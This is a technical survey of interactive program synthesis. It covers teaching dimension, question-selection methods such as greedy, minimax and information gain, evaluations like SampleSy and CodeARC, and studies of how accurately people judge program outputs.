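In a set C of candidate programs, each program c has a smallest set of examples that fits c and no other candidate. The teaching dimension of C, written TD(C), is the size of the largest of these sets.

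A teacher can identify a threshold rule with two examples, by showing that k gives "false" and k + 1 gives "true". A system asking questions needs ten because it doesn't know where the threshold is.

The system cannot guarantee that it will identify the program with fewer questions than the teaching dimension. Once it has identified a program, its questions and their answers form a set of examples that only that program fits, so a teacher could have used the same set.

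For the rules "x equals k", the teaching dimension is 1, because the teacher can show the one input that gives "true". Adding a program that always returns "false" raises it to 1,000. To teach that program, the teacher has to show all 1,000 inputs, because any input left out could be an exception. Goldman and Kearns prove that N − 1 is the highest possible teaching dimension for N candidates, and that whenever a set reaches it, removing a single program is enough to reduce it to 1. In this example, the program that is hard to teach is the one with no exceptions, which is usually the one people want.

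Their example of rectangles on a grid shows how much the user's own first example can help. Suppose a program accepts a square of a 20-by-20 grid if it lies inside some rectangle. There are 44,100 rectangles, so identifying one takes at least 16 yes/no questions. A teacher needs only six examples: two opposite corners, and one square just outside each side. A system that starts without an example may need 399 questions or more, because the rectangle might cover only one of the 400 squares. But if the user first points to any square inside the rectangle, the system can find all four sides by repeated halving in at most 16 questions.

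Jha and Seshia apply the teaching dimension to program synthesis methods that query an oracle and revise the program after each reply. They prove that if the set of candidates is finite and contains one correct program, any such method needs at least as many examples in the worst case as the teaching dimension. The bound holds whether the examples come from counterexamples or distinguishing inputs.

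The theorem gives only a lower bound, whose value is often unknown. Jha and Seshia say nobody has worked out the teaching dimension even for a simple language with loops and linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Since the teaching dimension can be as high as N − 1, they doubt that anyone can prove strong general limits on the number of examples without restricting the language.

With infinitely many candidate programs, a method may never finish. Jha and Seshia prove that using a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't increase the range of programs that counterexample-guided synthesis can eventually find. They leave open whether it makes the search faster.

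### Finding a good order

Even with a complete list of candidates, finding the smallest set of questions is hard. Suppose a system wants to confirm one program, P, using as few inputs as possible. Each input rules out the candidates that disagree with P on it, and together the inputs must rule out every candidate except P. Goldman and Kearns show that this problem is equivalent to *set cover*, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every object in a collection.

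Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Jha and Seshia use set cover to prove that synthesis with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard too, including when the system uses distinguishing inputs.

Many systems therefore use a *greedy* rule and always ask the question that divides the remaining probability most evenly. Dasgupta proved that this can't be too much worse than the best plan. Let Q* be the lowest possible average number of yes/no questions, and p_min the prior probability of the least likely candidate. The greedy rule then needs, on average, at most

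4 × Q* × ln(1/p_min)

questions. For N equally likely candidates, this is 4 ln N times the best average.

The proof relies on the fact that if a plan finishes in Q* questions on average, at least one of its questions must remove a share of the probability on the order of 1/Q*. The greedy rule will find a question that removes at least as much. It is harder to show that later greedy questions are also good, because the remaining candidates may be the ones for which even the best plan takes unusually long.

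The guarantee is loose. For the 1,000 threshold rules, it limits the average to about 276 questions, while the greedy rule takes at most ten. The guarantee is still useful because it applies to any set of candidates and any prior, and because asking in a poor order can take hundreds of questions when ten would be enough.

The greedy rule can require many more questions than the best plan because it does not account for how one question affects the next. A first question that splits the candidates less evenly may lead to a group that later questions can halve quickly. Dasgupta gives sets of N equally likely candidates for which the greedy rule requires more questions than the best plan by a factor on the order of log N / log log N.

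The gap can be much larger when the probabilities are very unequal. Dasgupta shows that, for any n, some set of 2n + 1 candidates takes the best plan fewer than three questions on average and the greedy rule at least n/2. With n = 100, the greedy rule averages at least 50 questions, and the least likely candidate has a probability of 1/2¹⁰¹. A language model can easily give a particular 100-token program a probability this small, since a probability of about 50% for each token is enough. The guarantee may therefore mean little for a prior taken directly from a language model.

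Later work covers more realistic conditions. A system that samples programs can only estimate which question divides the probability most evenly. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) describes how Golovin and Krause extended the guarantee to rules that are only approximately greedy. *Auditing* (2013) considers questions that take more effort to answer one way than another, for example when a user who rejects an output must also type the correct one. For N candidates, the worst-case effort under a greedy rule is then at most ln(N − 1) + 1 times the lowest possible, or about 7.9 times for 1,000 candidates.

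### Chosen inputs and random inputs

A system could also ask about random inputs instead of choosing them. Suppose a program returns "true" for numbers above some threshold between 0 and 1, all numbers in that range are equally common, and the user will accept errors on 1% of them. A system that chooses its inputs can find the threshold closely enough in seven questions, because halving the range seven times leaves less than 1% of it.

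With random inputs, a synthesizer can't closely locate the threshold until one of them happens to land near it. The chance that q random inputs all miss a particular 1% of the range is 0.99^q, which first drops below 5% when q is 299.

The same calculation applies to any program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs. It passes q random tests with probability (1 − ε)^q. Rejecting it with 95% confidence therefore takes 29 random labels if it is wrong on 10% of inputs, 299 if it is wrong on 1%, and 2,995 if it is wrong on 0.1%. A single distinguishing input would be enough in each case if the system had the right program to compare with the wrong one.

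These figures hold only if someone picked the program before seeing the labels. If the system tries 1,000 candidates and keeps one because it fits the labels, any of the wrong candidates could have fit by chance. It then takes 986 labels to be 95% confident that every candidate wrong on at least 1% of inputs has been ruled out.

An important advantage of random tests is that they work even if the intended program is not among the candidates. Angluin suggests them as a practical substitute for equivalence queries, since an expert who can't approve a whole program may still be able to label examples. But a user who checks 20 random rows and finds them all correct can be 95% confident only that the program is wrong on less than about 14% of rows, and the remaining errors may be the most important ones.

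Accepting a small error rate can make an impractical search practical. Finding a secret string of n binary digits exactly can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions, but Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed for an approximately right answer grows only in proportion to n. The string will soon turn up among the examples unless it is rare in the data, in which case missing it causes few errors.

A system that chooses its inputs may take them from the user's data or make up new ones. Wang and Dughmi show how much this choice can matter, using the example of a program that accepts points on one side of a straight line. If all the points in the data lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a system that can ask only about these points may have to ask about every one. If it can ask about any point in the plane, the number of questions grows only logarithmically with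 the accuracy required.

The first kind of limit applies to a spreadsheet tool that asks only about the user's rows, but not to a solver that constructs its own inputs. The limit may rarely matter, though. Dasgupta calculates that the average number of questions grows only with log m if every way of dividing m points on the circle is equally likely. He also warns that made-up inputs can be unnatural enough to bewilder people.

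### When earlier answers settle later questions

Choosing questions reduces the number needed, and much of that reduction comes from seeing each answer before choosing the next question. A system would need 999 inputs to identify one of the 1,000 threshold rules from a list fixed in advance, because the rules for k and k + 1 differ on only one number. It needs only ten if it can choose each input using the earlier answers.

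*Interactive Programming by Example* (Mayer, 2017) reports a similar reduction in questions for functions that print trees as text. A tree is structured data, such as a formula broken into its parts, which the function turns back into text like "1+1". For each kind of node in the tree, the function always puts the same text around the node's parts. If the user says that the number one prints as "1" and its negation prints as "-1", the system can work out without asking that its double negation prints as "--1".

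Mayer, Hamza and Kuncak (2017), in *Proactive Synthesis of Recursive Tree-to-String Functions from Examples*, prove that a set of tests whose size grows with the cube of the input's size is enough for problems of this kind, which matches a lower bound from 20 years earlier. According to a companion publication, *Proactive Synthesis of Recursive Tree-to-String Functions from Examples (Artifact)* (2017), their tool, Prosy, skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones, and the number left for the user grows only in proportion to the size of the input file. For a file of size 50, ignoring constant factors, the user would answer 50 questions instead of 125,000.

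This works because the form of the functions is so restricted. In Python, a program could print double negation in a special way, so a system that allowed for this would have to ask about it.

### What the counts assume

All of these counts assume that every answer is right, and the counts for chosen questions also assume that the intended program is among the candidates. Suppose the user wants to delete a value only when it directly follows an equal value, and the system has only the four programs from the first example. The system asks whether [1,2,1] should become [1,2], and the user correctly says no, because the list should stay as it is. It then asks whether [1,1] should become [1], and the user correctly says yes. The system then returns the program that keeps the last copy of each value, which turns [1,2,1] into [2,1]. If the system had instead asked the user to type the output for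 [1,2,1], the answer would have matched none of the four programs, showing that the right one was missing.

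## Methods for choosing the next question

In theory, the greedy rule compares every candidate program on every possible input before each question. Real languages have too many programs and inputs to do this while the user waits, so practical systems judge questions using a sample of programs. They differ in how they score a question, where the sample comes from and when they stop asking.

### Planning for the least helpful answer

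Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, score a question by its least helpful answer. For each input, their *minimax* rule groups the candidates by output and adds up the prior probability in each group. The best input is the one whose largest group is smallest:

q* = argmin_q max_a w(q, a),

where w(q, a) is the total probability of the candidates that return a on input q. SYNTRA, the system in which a language model answers in the user's place, chooses its inputs in much the same way.

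Ji and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small language that can express nine different programs. The table shows their outputs on two inputs.

| Program | x = −1, y = 1 | x = 2, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | −1 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 1 |
| The smaller of x and y | −1 | 1 |
| The larger of x and y | 1 | 2 |
| x if x ≤ 0, otherwise y | −1 | 1 |
| x if x ≥ 0, otherwise y | 1 | 2 |
| x if y ≤ 0, otherwise y | 1 | 1 |
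| x if y ≥ 0, otherwise y | −1 | 2 |

If all nine programs are equally likely, the two inputs are equally good. Each splits the programs into groups of four, four and one, so any answer rules out at least five.

A skewed prior can make the second input a much better question than the first. Suppose "x" and "the smaller of x and y" have a probability of 43% each, and the other seven programs have 2% each. Both likely programs return −1 on the first input, so that answer would leave programs with 90% of the probability. They return different values on the second input, where no answer leaves more than 49%. TiCoder's splitting score would not reflect this difference if its sample held one copy of each program, because it counts programs without weighting them by probability.

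Minimax scores depend only on the largest group. If another input split nine equally likely programs into one group of four and five groups of one, its minimax score would be no better than those of the inputs in the table. Information gain depends on every group, so it would be 2.28 bits for this input, compared with 1.39 bits for those in the table.

### Searching while the user thinks

Applying minimax exactly is hopeless even for this tiny language. If x and y are 32-bit integers, the system would have to check 9 × 2⁹⁶ combinations of program, input and answer. Ji and colleagues therefore built SampleSy, which works as follows:

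1. It samples programs from the candidates that fit all the answers so far, in proportion to their prior probability.
2. An SMT solver looks for an input on which only a few of the sampled programs agree. SampleSy lowers the permitted number until the solver finds no such input, then asks about the last one found.
3. While the user works out the answer, SampleSy samples more programs and checks whether any two remaining candidates still differ on some input. When none do, it stops.

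The sample can be small. With 20 programs instead of up to 5,000, SampleSy needed 3.6% more questions on one set of tasks and 0.5% more on another. Ji and colleagues limit the sample so that the user never waits more than two seconds for a question.

SampleSy keeps asking questions until the candidate programs no longer disagree, which took as many as 18 questions. EpsSy, a second system from the same paper, accepts a small risk of error in return for fewer questions. It stops when nearly all of the sampled programs behave identically, or when a program recommended by a separate synthesizer has matched the user's answers to enough hard questions. A hard question is one that would have roughly an even chance of exposing the recommended program if it were wrong.

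Ji and colleagues compared both systems with one that asks about a random distinguishing input. They used 16 program-repair tasks taken from real Java bugs and 150 text tasks in a FlashFill-like language, one of which had 5.3 × 10⁹¹ candidate programs. The table gives the average number of questions.

| Method | Repair tasks | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing input | 12.96 | 4.08 |
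| SampleSy | 7.38 | 3.46 |
| EpsSy | 6.54 | 2.91 |

Choosing questions carefully rather than at random saved more than five questions on the repair tasks but less than one on the text tasks. In the text tasks, the system could ask only about rows already in the data, an average of about 46 per task, and even random selection needed only about four questions. EpsSy returned a wrong program 0.60% of the time.

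That low error rate was measured in an experiment, and the theory behind EpsSy doesn't guarantee it. Under the theorem, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% in sessions of up to 20 questions has two requirements: the recommended program must survive at least 17 hard questions, and the system must sample more than 14,000 programs in each round. In the main experiment, a program had to survive five hard questions.

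The simulated user also made SampleSy's task easier by never making a mistake and by taking a full minute to answer each question, which left plenty of time to sample programs in the background. A user who answers in five seconds would leave much less time.

Ji and colleagues also varied the prior. Their default gives every program size the same total probability, so a given short program is more likely than a given long one. Treating all programs as equally likely raised SampleSy's average from 7.38 to 9.94 questions on the repair tasks, still fewer than asking at random, and lowered it slightly on the text tasks, from 3.46 to 3.33. A rough prior was good enough in these tests, but SampleSy stops only when all remaining candidates agree, so a bad prior can add questions without changing the final program.

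### Choosing among spreadsheet rows

*Significant inputs* are rows of the user's own data that the system picks out as worth asking about. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* gives a method for finding them by information gain, using a convenient identity. Writing H for entropy,

H(program | answer) = H(program) − H(answer).

The left side is the average uncertainty about the program after the answer. To minimize it, the system should ask the question whose answer it can least predict. Suppose three equally likely programs return "1", "1" and "11" on one row, and "a", "1" and "-1" on another. The answer gives 0.92 bits of information on the first row and 1.58 bits on the second, so the second row is the better question.

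Unlike TiCoder, which ignores crashes, the method counts each program's failure as a different output, so a row on which all three programs fail scores 1.58 bits. Asking about such a row makes sense in a spreadsheet, since the user presumably wants a value in that cell.

A table may have tens of thousands of rows, and users expect a response within about half a second, so the system groups similar rows and considers only a few from each group. It can group rows by their text or by the output of the current best program. If a program meant to extract years returns "2015" on most rows but "25 D" on one, that row is probably worth asking about.

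The evaluation covered 791 tasks. In the table, a "needless" question is one where the current program already gave the right output. The answer can still rule out other candidate programs, but the question looks like a waste of time to the user. The last column shows how many times the user had to find a mistake because the system hadn't asked about it.

| Version | Solved within one round | Solved within four rounds | Needless questions | Mistakes left to the user |
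|---|---|---|---|---|
| User looks for wrong rows | 11 | 184 | 0 | 4,840 |
| System chooses, no grouping | 11 | 184 | 5,082 | 3 |
| System chooses, rows grouped by output | 409 | 717 | 276 | 193 |

Without grouping, information gain solved no more tasks in four rounds than the user did alone. It found nearly all the mistakes but asked more than six needless questions per task. Grouping by output removed most of those questions. This probably explains most of the improvement, because the ungrouped version usually had every row to choose from and could have picked the same rows. With grouping, however, the user had to find 193 mistakes instead of 3, and overlooking one could be far worse than confirming a few correct cells. A round took a median of 0.8 seconds.

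Ji and several colleagues returned to the problem of speed in *Improving Oracle-Guided Inductive Synthesis by Efficient Question Selection*, presented at the programming conference SPLASH (2023). They released the accompanying tool, LearnSy, as *Artifact for OOPSLA'23* (2023).

### Training a network to ask

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Query*, train a neural network to produce the next input directly from the examples so far, without a search. The network represents the examples as a probability distribution over programs, and training rewards inputs whose answers make the hidden program more likely than the other programs in the batch. A separate network then generates the program from the collected examples.

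They tested this on Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid, and on short programs that process lists of numbers. They always used five questions, so better questions could improve the programs but not reduce the number of questions. The table gives the percentage of programs that were correct on all 100 examples. The hand-designed inputs came from earlier benchmarks, whose builders knew the hidden program and could choose inputs that ran most of its branches.

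| Task | Random inputs | Hand-designed inputs | Learned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel | 32.28 | 47.60 | 48.48 |
| Lists, programs of length 4 | 52.03 | 80.26 | 68.20 |
| Lists, programs up to length 12 | 24.49 | 39.88 | 32.94 |

On Karel, the network matched the hand-designed inputs without seeing the hidden program, but on lists it closed only about half of the gap. Huang and colleagues also report tests on lists in which learned inputs slightly beat hand-designed ones. In those tests, though, the search ended only when it had reproduced the hidden program's own statements, which a real system couldn't check.

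The network's questions would also be tedious for a person to answer. A Karel question is a 16-by-16 grid with obstacles and markers, and the user would have to work out where everything ends up. A list question can contain 20 numbers between −256 and 255. In these experiments the hidden program answered the questions, so no person had to.

### A language model as the prior

SampleSy and significant inputs rely on restricted languages in which a system can sample programs systematically. Chan and Cotterell apply information gain to Python, with a language model supplying both the programs and their prior probabilities. The user gives one or more examples and no description in words. Their algorithm works as follows:

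1. A language model writes 64 inputs similar to the user's examples. Programs that give the same output on all 64 form one class.
2. The model writes 64 programs from the examples. The system discards those that don't fit and adds up the weight of the programs in each class.
3. If one class has more than half of the total weight, the system returns a program from it.
4. Otherwise, it asks for the output on whichever of the 64 inputs has the highest information gain, and discards the programs that disagree with the answer.
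5. If the remaining weight rests on too few programs, the model writes 64 new ones with all the examples so far in its prompt. The system then goes back to step 3.

All the programs in a class give the same outputs on these 64 inputs. If the questions use only these inputs, each answer keeps or removes a class as a whole, which makes it simpler to track the remaining programs.

The weights matter once the model has written new programs in step 5. Its prompt now contains extra examples, which make some programs more likely than they were under the original prompt. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the system gives each program that fits the examples an *importance weight*, which is its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose the new prompt raises one program's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and another's from 0.002 to 0.004. Their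 weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so if each appears once in the sample, the second counts five times as much.

When Chan and Cotterell gave all fitting programs equal weight instead of using importance weights, as Kobalczyk and colleagues do, all six of their models needed significantly more examples, but accuracy didn't change significantly. Calculating importance weights requires the probability of every token in a program, which companies that sell access to a model don't always provide.

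### Why seven questions are enough

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Let p be the prior probability of the right class, after the user's first examples. Let γ be the number of bits that every answer is guaranteed to carry, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely output. This is the quantity that minimax maximises, expressed in bits. If p is at most 1/2, the algorithm stops after at most

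⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

If p = 1/64 and γ = 0.8, then 1/(2p) is 32. Its base-2 logarithm is 5, and 5/0.8 is 6.25. Rounding down and adding one gives seven questions.

This is because a correct answer eliminates other classes but never the right one. A guarantee of 0.8 bits means that no output had a probability above 57%, so each answer removes at least 43% of the probability and multiplies the right class's share by at least 1.74. That share grows from 1/64 to at least 44% after six answers, and the seventh takes it past half, to at least 76%.

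The limit applies to when the algorithm stops, but it may stop on a wrong class. Answers remove classes without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain. If a wrong class starts with a probability of 1/4 and the right one with 1/64, the wrong class stays 16 times as likely until a question separates them. The proof shows that the algorithm returns a wrong class exactly when a class with a higher prior probability than the right one has agreed with every answer. This assumes exact probabilities, which a sample of 64 programs can only estimate.

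Even a program from the right class may be wrong on inputs outside the 64. Chan and Cotterell bound the share of such errors, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

(ln(1/p₀) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where p₀ is the returned program's own prior probability and N is the number of test inputs. For p₀ = 1/64, 95% confidence and 64 inputs, this gives 11%. But if the language model gives the program a probability of only 1/2¹⁰⁰, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless, and about 7,200 inputs would be needed to bring it down to 1%. The user wouldn't have to label the extra inputs. They would divide the programs into finer classes, however, leaving the right class with a smaller prior and potentially requiring more questions.

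### The results on CodeARC

CodeARC is a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, from beginners' exercises to competition problems. A system is given some examples, queries the hidden function on inputs it chooses, and submits a program. A testing tool then searches for an input on which the program is wrong. Chan and Cotterell used a version with the functions' names removed and allowed 30 examples in total.

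They compared their algorithm with CodeARC's own agent, in which a language model chooses the inputs and when to stop. Unlike the algorithm, the agent could also submit up to two programs for checking and receive a counterexample. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Agent, 1 starting example | Algorithm, 1 starting example | Agent, 10 starting examples | Algorithm, 10 starting examples |
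|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

The largest gain was 22 points, for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples. Ministral-8B did worse with the algorithm in both settings. Even the best success rate was 41.5%, so most attempts produced a wrong program or none. These are small open models, and a current frontier model would probably write a correct program more often.

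One of the algorithm's advantages in the one-example setting is smaller than the table suggests. A model given all ten examples generated the 64 test inputs, even when the algorithm was given only one. When Chan and Cotterell regenerated the inputs from that one example, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 28.0% for Qwen2.5-32B and by at most 2 points for the other models.

They also report that the algorithm used up to 10.5 fewer examples than the agent, with Qwen2.5-7B averaging 9.0 instead of 19.5. But runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one given at the start, so the algorithm had usually asked just one or two questions. The overall average is higher because in 24% of runs no sampled program fit the answers. Counting each of those runs as 30 examples and the rest as 2.5 gives an average of 9.1, close to the reported 9.0.

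The algorithm is too slow for a spreadsheet. It took 102 to 258 seconds per problem and made 32 to 78 requests to the model. The agent was even slower, at 289 to 991 seconds.

### Better questions or better programs

Chan and Cotterell replaced information gain with other ways of choosing an input, including random choice. Information gain needed 0.3 to 1.2 fewer examples per run than random choice, and its accuracy was within 2 percentage points for every model. For Qwen2.5-32B, random choice was slightly more accurate (35.3% against 33.5%), though this is within the noise. A version of minimax with equal weights needed 0.5 to 0.9 more examples than their method on the three models tested, again with no significant difference in accuracy.

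Asking questions chosen by information gain was 2 to 12 points more accurate than returning a program from the largest initial class without asking anything. But if the sample contained a correct program, almost any sensible series of questions would find it, so sampling more programs helped more than choosing better questions. Accuracy was still rising when Chan and Cotterell increased the sample from 64 to 256 programs.

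This seems to conflict with the results for TiCoder and for Kobalczyk and colleagues, where choosing better questions often raised accuracy. Different stopping rules probably explain the discrepancy. Those systems asked a fixed number of questions, so a poor question took the place of a better one. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm continues until one class has a majority, so a poor question usually only leads to another question.

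### Stopping too soon

The majority rule works only if the model's probabilities are reasonable. If the hidden functions followed the prior and the estimates were exact, a class with more than half of the weight would be right more than half of the time. Across the six models tested on CodeARC with one starting example, only 28% to 48% of the runs that stopped because a class had a majority returned a correct program.

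Olmo3-7B is the clearest case, stopping on a wrong program in 63% of all runs and on a right one in 24%. It also used the fewest examples on average of any model, but this partly reflects how readily it stopped on wrong programs, rather than efficiency.

A wrong class can win a majority because the model rates it as much more plausible than the right one, or because few or none of the 64 programs belong to the right class. In the second case, the remaining programs may agree on every test input, so the system has no question left that would distinguish them. Requiring 90% of the weight instead of 50% might catch some errors of the first kind. A typical run that returned a program used fewer than 3 of the 30 allowed examples, so there was room to try this.

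CodeARC may also exaggerate the problem. Chan and Cotterell point out that its functions may not be ones people would find plausible, and a prior could be better calibrated for plausible ones. The models also had to guess each function from examples alone. Even a short description from the user, such as "remove the duplicates", would rule out many wrong programs before the first question.

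## How reliably people judge what a program should output

The question counts in the last two sections are based on the assumption that every answer is right, but people can accept a wrong output, reject a right one or type a wrong one. In the few experiments that measured these errors, the share of wrong answers ranged from under 10% to more than half, depending on who answered and what they had to judge.

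### TiCoder's study with programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, some from Microsoft and some of them PhD students. Each did three tasks adapted from MBPP:

- Check whether a string consists of two lowercase sequences joined by one underscore.
- Find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0.
- Find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers.

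Each task came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from MBPP. Participants had 15 minutes to say which program was correct, if any. They could run the programs but not edit them.

Participants worked with three assistants. One showed all five programs. The other two were versions of TiCoder that first asked about the same two test inputs. One version showed outputs and asked for "pass" or "fail", and the other asked the participant to type the outputs. The planned design was a Latin square, in which each participant uses every assistant once, each time on a different task, and each assistant is paired with each task equally often.

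| Average | No tests | Judge shown outputs | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Participants were significantly more likely to get the task right when they judged shown outputs than when they had no tests. Supplying the outputs themselves did not significantly improve their success over having no tests, and the two assistants with tests did not differ significantly from each other. Participants reported a significantly lower mental load with both assistants that used tests. Times did not differ significantly, so answering the tests didn't noticeably slow people down.

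The groups were small. The published averages of 0.84 and 0.64 aren't possible if 15 people used each assistant once, but they fit 13 sessions with the pass-or-fail assistant and 17 with the one that asked for outputs. The scores would then be 6 out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17. With 11 successes in 13 sessions, the true success rate could plausibly be from 58% to 96%.

If the groups with tests answered them correctly, TiCoder left them only three or four programs to choose from instead of five. This raised the chance that a random guess would be right from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That difference is far too small to explain a gain of 44 points, but having less code to read presumably helped as well. The study also deliberately used tests that would each catch one or two of the faulty programs. It is therefore evidence that TiCoder's whole procedure can help, but its correctness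 scores don't measure how well people judge outputs.

### Recognising an output and working it out

Participants' answers to individual tests show more directly how reliably they judge outputs. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, so the correct output for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who saw this test with 0 as the output accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 0 and half answered 3.

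Only about ten people answered this question in either form, but the contrast is striking. Everyone may have accepted 0 because seeing it reminded them of the words "starting from 0", or because it looked plausible and they didn't work out the output themselves.

Showing people the wrong output, 3, would help separate these explanations. Fakhoury and colleagues didn't try this, and they warn that participants might not always have caught the mistake. Some probably would have missed it, since half of the people who worked out the answer themselves got 3.

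One test in the underscore task listed True as the expected output for "Hello_world", and everyone who judged it said that it should fail. Of the five people who had to supply the output themselves, one answered True. This error is easy to spot because the request specified lowercase letters and the H is a capital. The wrong output 3 is harder to spot because it is the obvious answer to anyone who has overlooked the starting point. A language model that has misread the request will tend to write plausible wrong outputs like 3.

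### Checking tests written by a machine

Software testers had to judge what a program should output long before language models existed. EvoSuite, which generates tests for Java programs, runs a program and records whatever it returns as the expected output. If the program is faulty, the recorded output may be wrong, and a person has to notice the error.

Pastore, Mariani and Fraser (2013), in *CrowdOracles*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to judge the expected results in tests. The workers saw a test and the program's documentation. They could accept, correct or delete each expected result, or say that the documentation didn't settle it. One test, for example, wrongly asserted that a newly created stack was not empty.

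Pastore and colleagues asked workers to judge whether the expected results in software tests were correct. When anyone could take part, 62% of the answers were wrong, and workers recognised only 20% of the wrong results. When workers first had to pass a short quiz about Java lists, the share of wrong answers fell to 10% on 21 tests of a well-documented stack class, with 20 workers per test. It was 31% on four harder tests based on real bugs in libraries with less clear documentation. Those four tests contained only seven expected results, so the 31% could easily have been different with another selection.

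The qualified workers accepted correct results 90% of the time on the simple tests but only 46% of the time on the harder ones. In one case, a program created a table with an initial capacity of 174, and the table then correctly reported a capacity of 3. Workers thought the answer should be 174, and little in the documentation suggested otherwise.

Asking more people removed the errors on the simple tests but not on the harder ones. Pastore and colleagues combined the 20 answers and accepted a verdict if at least 60% of workers agreed on it. None of the verdicts on the simple tests was wrong, but two of the seven on the harder tests were. The mistakes were apparently scattered on the simple tests, whereas many workers shared a misunderstanding on the harder ones.

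Workers who recognised a wrong result usually corrected it properly, 87% of the time on the simple tests and 95% on the harder ones. These rates can't be compared fairly with the seemingly worse performance of TiCoder's participants on [1,2,4,6], because only workers who had already noticed a mistake supplied an output, and they were probably the more careful ones.

People did much worse when they had to judge general rules. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) gave 30 students at two Korean universities rules generated by Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and reports what was true every time. Each student had a printout of one of three small Java classes and 84 to 127 rules to mark as correct or incorrect. Depending on the Java class and the university, students on average misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct rules and 26.1% to 58.6% of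 the incorrect ones.

One incorrect rule stated that reading the top of a stack returns "null", Java's marker for no value, exactly when the stack is empty. The rule is wrong because a user can also put "null" on the stack, which is easy to overlook. The stack was the smallest of the three classes, yet it had the highest error rate for incorrect rules, 58.6%.

These rates probably overstate how often people would misjudge a single output. A rule covers every input, so students had to think of an exception to spot a false one, and some had only about 25 seconds per rule. They could also read the code, and were judging what it did rather than what anyone wanted it to do. In both groups, students were significantly worse at recognising false rules than at confirming true ones. If the same holds for outputs, people checking a model's tests will be more likely to misjudge a wrong test than a correct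 one.

Test-generation tools rest on the assumption that testing becomes easier when people only have to check results. In *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and McMinn (2015) point out that this assumption had persisted for decades without conclusive evidence. EvoSuite's *Does Automated Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* summarizes their earlier experiment, in which generated tests increased code coverage by up to 300% but did not measurably increase the number of bugs developers found. Some of the tests may never have reached a bug, so the result can't be attributed entirely to people overlooking wrong outputs.

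### Judging examples instead of code

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested people on distinguishing inputs in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They built a tool called PICK that shows the user such inputs as examples. For a regular expression, each example is a string that the user accepts, rejects or marks as "unsure". PICK eliminates a candidate after two answers against it.

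The participants were crowdworkers with some programming experience, 50 in each group. A control group read the candidates and chose one without seeing any examples. The other two groups judged examples, one with the list of candidates on screen and one without. The table shows the percentage who reached the right result on four regular expressions and three access policies (rules about who may do what with a document or a machine).

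| Problem | Read the candidates | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting policy | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Grading policy | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Technology policy | 46 | 60 | 64 |

The groups that judged examples did better on every problem, although several of the differences were not significant. Reading regular expressions was hard even for people who used them regularly. None of the 13 regular users in the control group got both the a-and-b words and the dates right.

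Judging examples was unreliable, however, since between 16% and 42% of the people who saw only examples ended with the wrong result. These figures are failure rates per problem, and the error rate per answer could be much lower. In a further experiment on formulas about sequences of coloured lights, participants who found the right formula gave a median of 8 to 16 answers, depending on the problem. If someone gives 14 answers and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, they will make at most one mistake about 58% of the time. The success rate across the three formula problems was 56%, so a modest error rate per answer could explain many of the failures.

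The scores for dates may overstate participants' accuracy. None of the candidates was correct, so participants succeeded by rejecting them all, which can also happen through careless answers. In the access policy problems, which did have right answers, participants who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the control group to mistakenly eliminate every policy. Prasad and colleagues argue that ending with no policy is safer than ending with a subtly wrong one, which is reasonable if the user then tries again.

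### What makes answers go wrong

Edge cases cause many of the mistakes. The wrong outputs that TiCoder's participants supplied were for edge cases, and the rules that nearly all of the students misjudged also involved unusual behaviour, such as "null" on a stack. This is a problem for any method that relies on distinguishing inputs, because good candidate programs tend to agree on ordinary inputs, and the inputs that separate them are often the ones people find hardest to judge.

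A system can't easily avoid wrong judgments by picking better users or simpler questions. Staats and colleagues found no strong link between students' accuracy and their grades, their years of programming, or the length of the rule. Most rules were neither easy for everyone nor hard for everyone. The basic qualifying test in *CrowdOracles* may have made such a difference because it excluded people who couldn't read the tests at all.

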